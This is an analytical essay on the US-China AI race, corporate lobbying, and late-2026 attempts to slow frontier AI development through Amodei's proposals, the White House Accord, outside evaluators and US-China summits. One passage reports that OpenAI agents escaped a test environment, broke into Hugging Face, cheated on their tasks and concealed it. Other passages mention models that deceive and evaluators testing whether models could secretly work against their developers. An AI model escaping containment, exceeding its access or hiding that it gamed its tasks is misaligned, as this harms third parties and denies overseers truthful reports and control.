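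A short lead weakens the case for racing, because the leader's advantage soon disappears. But it also makes it look more dangerous to stop while others continue. If American developers lead by three months and Chinese developers keep their pace, a six-month American pause would put the Chinese developers three months ahead.

They might not keep up this pace, because some of it seems to come from copying. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is common, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

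On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

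If the accusation is right, these companies want to be close to the frontier, whatever Beijing's plans emphasise, but they depend partly on having American models to copy. Faster American progress would then speed up Chinese progress. An American pause would slow Chinese progress but probably not stop it, because Chinese developers do original work too. Arbel and Tokson mention reports that Meta set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods.

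Even if wide use of AI matters most, it is unclear whether China or the United States is ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that surveys contradict each other about which country uses AI more. In one from July 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organisations and 65 percent of American ones said they used generative AI. Asia Society reports that Chinese models were four of the six most used in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. That ranking covers only part of the market, because many large companies buy directly from American laboratories instead.

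### Why American leaders fear a Chinese lead

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made an argument that holds even if China has no interest in AGI. In a 2025 essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that if the US and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses. He added that this, combined with its large industrial base, might give China a commanding lead in everything. Arbel and Tokson's point about leaking knowledge doesn't answer this argument, because if American advances reach China within months, the country with more factories may gain more from them.

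Politicians also warn against abstaining from the race. President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* records. He had earlier called AI dangerous but said that "if it's going to happen, we have to take the lead over China", according to Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, predicting that future armies would consist of drones and robots run by AI. It also notes that Trump and Biden both believed America had to stay ahead. Their agreement is modest evidence that the fear of falling behind is more than one party's talking point, though both governments took advice from some of the same agencies and companies.

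The greatest fear is that AI could let one side destroy the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), because the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off networks. In the same volume, Karl Mueller observes that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain this ability might still attack first.

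### Who gains from the story

Companies have used fear of China to ask for what they wanted. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, begins with China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China. Two years earlier, he was courting the Chinese government and had himself photographed jogging through Tiananmen Square.

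Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they called for more Pentagon spending on AI. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

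*The Influence Machine* recounts a WIRED investigation that found a group called Build American AI had paid social media influencers for messages about the race without disclosing the funding. The group belongs to a political network that has raised more than $140 million in contributions and pledges from AI executives and investors, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Critics on both left and right object to how AI companies invoke competition with China. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) accuses the industry of using China to avoid democratic control. In *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection*, Grogan, a former Trump adviser, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of using patriotic language to protect themselves from Chinese competitors.

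None of this shows how much the lobbying changed policy. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, and the chip export controls of October 2022 cost American chip makers sales. Transformer traces those controls partly to researchers and officials who worried about catastrophic risks and had no AI product to sell. It discloses that its main funder had supported some of the organisations involved.

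### Self-interest as a cause of the race

A speaker's interest in a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. The Army, Navy and Air Force all had a stake in their missile estimates, but the Army and Navy's low estimate was fairly close, while the Air Force's high one was badly wrong. The structural argument is that an actor who believes p and L are high will probably build, wherever those beliefs came from, so it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

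The lobbying does suggest that the pressure is less fixed than it looks. If a company's campaign raises an official's estimate of p from 20 to 40 percent, part of the pressure comes from people who could have acted differently. But competition rewards such campaigns, since a defence start-up that warns about China may win a contract over one that doesn't. If the present executives stopped giving these warnings, new ones would have reason to repeat them. Self-interested talk can therefore result from competition as well as contribute to it.

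Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. The evidence that this has already happened is weaker for AI than for missiles. American chip controls gave Beijing a strong reason to develop its own chips, as the security dilemma would predict. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. American laboratories would also compete with each other even if China had no AI industry. Talk of a race with China has probably intensified an existing commercial race, partly by helping to justify lighter American rules.

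The fact that people are racing doesn't prove that racing benefits them. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast may be a bad choice even for a selfish actor. People who race show that they expect to gain from it, but they may have underestimated C, the full cost, and overestimated p.

### Telling sincere fear from convenient fear

People can give the same speeches whether their fear is sincere or merely convenient, so better evidence of sincerity is whether they act on it against their own interests. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Amodei said selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future", while Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, accepted some controls but wanted American technology to spread abroad. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reported that Sacks had already cited the race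 to justify selling chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. AMD sells chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want to buy them, so both executives favoured the policy that suited their company.

Anthropic's decision that same month to stop serving companies with majority Chinese ownership is more informative. An executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. It is still not a clean test, because the ban may also have made it harder for competitors to distil Anthropic's models.

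A laboratory that truly feared Chinese access to its models would also spend money to protect them from theft, even when this slowed its research. If it asked for lighter regulation because of China but left its models easy to steal, its stated fear would look self-serving. Arbel and Tokson think security at American AI companies is often too weak to stop skilled government hackers.

People who sincerely warn of a race should also be able to say in advance what would reassure them. For example, they might watch Chinese data-centre construction, chip purchases and state funding for AGI. If all of these stayed low and their warnings did not soften, they would resemble the US Air Force in September 1961, which kept its high estimate of Soviet missile numbers after most other agencies had cut theirs.

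Private records can help show whether officials believe their public claims about a race, but they can also mislead. Transformer cites Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, which suggests that the officials meant what they said in public. But the Air Force also put its inflated numbers into secret documents, and those documents influenced budgets.

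Many people probably have both kinds of fear. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, then started a hedge fund that invested in chips, energy and data centres. He backed his forecast with money, which suggests he believed it, but he also stood to profit if he persuaded others. The fund had grown to $45 billion before it collapsed in July 2026, according to Jacobin.

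Inspections that show what a rival is doing can calm someone who sincerely fears that rival. They are less likely to persuade someone who would lose a contract or an exemption if the rival proved harmless. In that case, disclosing who pays for the warnings about the rival may help more.

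## Attempts to slow AI development together

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were cheating on their assigned tasks and concealed it. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a report on the break-in. In late September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). California sued the company in November, citing the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

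The break-in changed what the heads of the laboratories were willing to say in public, and in September the leaders of four competing laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Their actions over the next three months are a good test of whether competitors who say they want restraint can achieve it.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

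Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how these problems arise and try to fix them. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier laboratory gives outside evaluators access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
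2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step supports the other two, because it would let laboratories see whether their rivals keep an agreement.

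In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei also accepted that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down alone. He hoped for an extra year or two, but in November he wrote that American laboratories were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). By his figures, the first two steps probably can't gain enough time unless China also slows down or something holds it back. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express).

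### How rivals and the White House replied

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon. In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

They meant different things by slowing down. Altman said that progress should be slower than it could be, but would still be rapid. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first concern, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

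David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call for a slowdown was an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown, repeating that whoever wins AI wins.

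In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. His description fits a coordination game better, because stopping a race in a prisoner's dilemma would take penalties for cheating as well as assurance.

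### When a joint slowdown breaks the law

AI companies that agree to slow development may violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output without considering whether they had benefits. An agreement to delay new models could look like a limit on output, since customers would wait longer for better products while each company saved the cost of keeping up with the others. The government can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

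Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and said that anyone who wanted an exception should ask Congress. Laboratories that defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

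Cooperation on safety can also hide an agreement to do less about it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled that year by promising not to make such agreements.

Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He is right about most safety work, because a laboratory can delay its own model, admit evaluators and publish its safety methods without a rival's agreement. Antitrust law also allows competitors to set technical standards together, within limits, and to lobby together for a law.

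An agreement among laboratories to limit their pace is legally riskier, but a laboratory that won't slow down alone needs one. Even a public offer to slow down if others do the same might cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons that had used a call with analysts to offer its rival a truce on prices.

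Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed a waiver for the leading laboratories. He argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology. Gomez has an interest too, because Cohere competes with those companies, but a waiver could well let the laboratories agree on standards that suit themselves.

A law that imposed the same limit on every frontier laboratory would avoid most of this problem, because the laboratories would be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement. The president may also have a quicker method under the Defense Production Act, which lets him sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Lawyers could dispute whether it covers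 an AI slowdown, but a president who opposes a slowdown has no reason to use it. Antitrust law was therefore an obstacle to the second step, though the administration's opposition probably mattered more.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir, along with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

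The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

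Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's measures.

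The accord includes the least demanding part of Amodei's proposal but not the slowdown, since it does not limit how fast a company may train or release models. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start, while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant.

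On 3 December officials met the six companies again and set deadlines, which CNA listed. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have its board committee meet. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January which auditor a company has hired. But a company could meet all of them without slowing its AI development.

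### The evaluators who got in

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

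| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
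| If they disagree | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but OpenAI's programme falls short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

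Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise, although Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company had fully delivered. The main obstacle was commercial secrecy, because information about whether a model is dangerous can also reveal how the company built it. CNA cited a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

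Rivals who want to know whether a laboratory has slowed down need evaluators to check its pace. METR checked Anthropic's pace when it estimated how much research there had accelerated. OpenAI's four assessors have other tasks, such as judging whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Their reports may make OpenAI safer without showing Anthropic or Google whether OpenAI has slowed down.

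Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors work for public authorities, and banks can't choose their supervisors. Supervisors can also see confidential records because the law requires them to keep those records secret. A similar law for AI would let evaluators see a laboratory's training schedule. They could then tell the public whether the laboratory had kept to a limit, without revealing its methods. The law would also stop laboratories from choosing who examines them.

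### What the laboratories did

The clearest slowdown has been Anthropic's. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the training delay, and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January.

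Six weeks is short compared with the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. He called it "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay would cut that lead roughly in half, assuming Anthropic's other research slows as much. It probably slows less, since researchers can keep improving methods while they wait to train the model.

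Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. When it trains a model that advances the frontier, researchers may not use that model to help develop future models for 14 days, except in safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for a law that would include a similar limit for every frontier company. He suggested 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

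A fixed wait before a laboratory can use its newest model has more effect as AI speeds up research. Suppose a laboratory needs 120 days to build each successor with the newest model's help. A 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by 12 percent and a 90-day wait by 75 percent. If AI cuts the work to 30 days, the 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 47 percent and the 90-day wait by 300 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because the laboratory could keep working with its older models during the wait.

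Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait it wants the law to require. The gap gives some indication of how much restraint depends on what rivals do. It also suggests that proof of a rival's conduct may not be enough for Anthropic, since Amodei wants a law that binds everyone.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The releases show no sign of a slower pace, but they don't prove Hassabis's endorsement of the slowdown was insincere, because Google may have trained some of the models before he gave it. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which is what Amodei most wanted to limit.

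Altman said OpenAI postponed its share offering because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The postponement may ease the pressure to show fast growth, but it is not a delay in developing AI. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, from private investors, who will expect growth too.

### Whether the call served its authors

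In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, which was asking for a slowdown, was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules designed for laboratories with many lawyers would let the largest companies write the rules and keep others out.

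A joint slowdown would suit a leading company, which could stay ahead at less cost and risk. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Warnings about dangerous AI can also sound like advertising. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though the company had to disclose serious risks.

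Some evidence points the other way. Martin noted that AI shares fell after the call, which a company would not want two months before a record share sale. A limit on recursive self-improvement would also first restrict the laboratories closest to it, and Anthropic appears to be one of them. Amodei opposes using a federal law to weaken state safety rules or to shield AI companies from lawsuits, although companies often seek both. Anthropic also delayed its own model, the sort of voluntary step Sacks had demanded.

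Self-interest therefore helps explain why Anthropic would like everyone to slow down together, but explains much less well why it slowed down alone. Whether a particular rule protects the leaders depends on its design. Smaller companies could still catch up under a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier. They would have more to fear if the accord's six signers wrote standards that only large companies could afford to meet.

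Other critics think Amodei asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first.

### Three summits with China

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that a fourth meeting was expected in Miami in December. The September summit produced the clearest results on AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

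Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the United States should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent said the two presidents' understanding on military decisions also ruled out autonomous AI for "major military actions".

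Amodei's first essay ranked possible agreements by difficulty, as the Los Angeles Times described:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
2. tests of models before release, perhaps under a global standards body;
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement;
4. a substantial limit on the overall pace of development, or even a pause.

The incident channel falls below the first level because it restricts nothing. It could still stop an accident from turning into a conflict, for example if a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese network and Beijing mistook it for an attack. The military understanding is closer to the first level, but unless the two governments write it down, neither can say exactly what would violate it.

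Neither government accepted the idea of slowing down together. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the country led by at least a year and that a country in the lead does not open up to its rival. If he is right about the lead, the United States could slow down for several months and still be ahead. Alberto reported that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

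Chinese suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's plan combines a slowdown with export controls. A US rule that further restricted China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The controls protect American laboratories' lead and so make it easier for them to slow down, but also give China less reason to believe that a joint limit would treat both sides equally.

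Distrust therefore stopped the third step before verification became the main difficulty. A ban on helping anyone build biological weapons would be easiest to start with, since neither country would have to give up its position in AI. A limit on the speed of AI development would require much more. Each government could place its own inspectors in its country's laboratories and exchange a few facts that the other could partly check, such as when large training runs began and how many chips they used. China might also want easier access to chips in return, as in the bargain between leader and laggard in *The IAEA Solution*, but Trump has said that he is "not looking to open it up".
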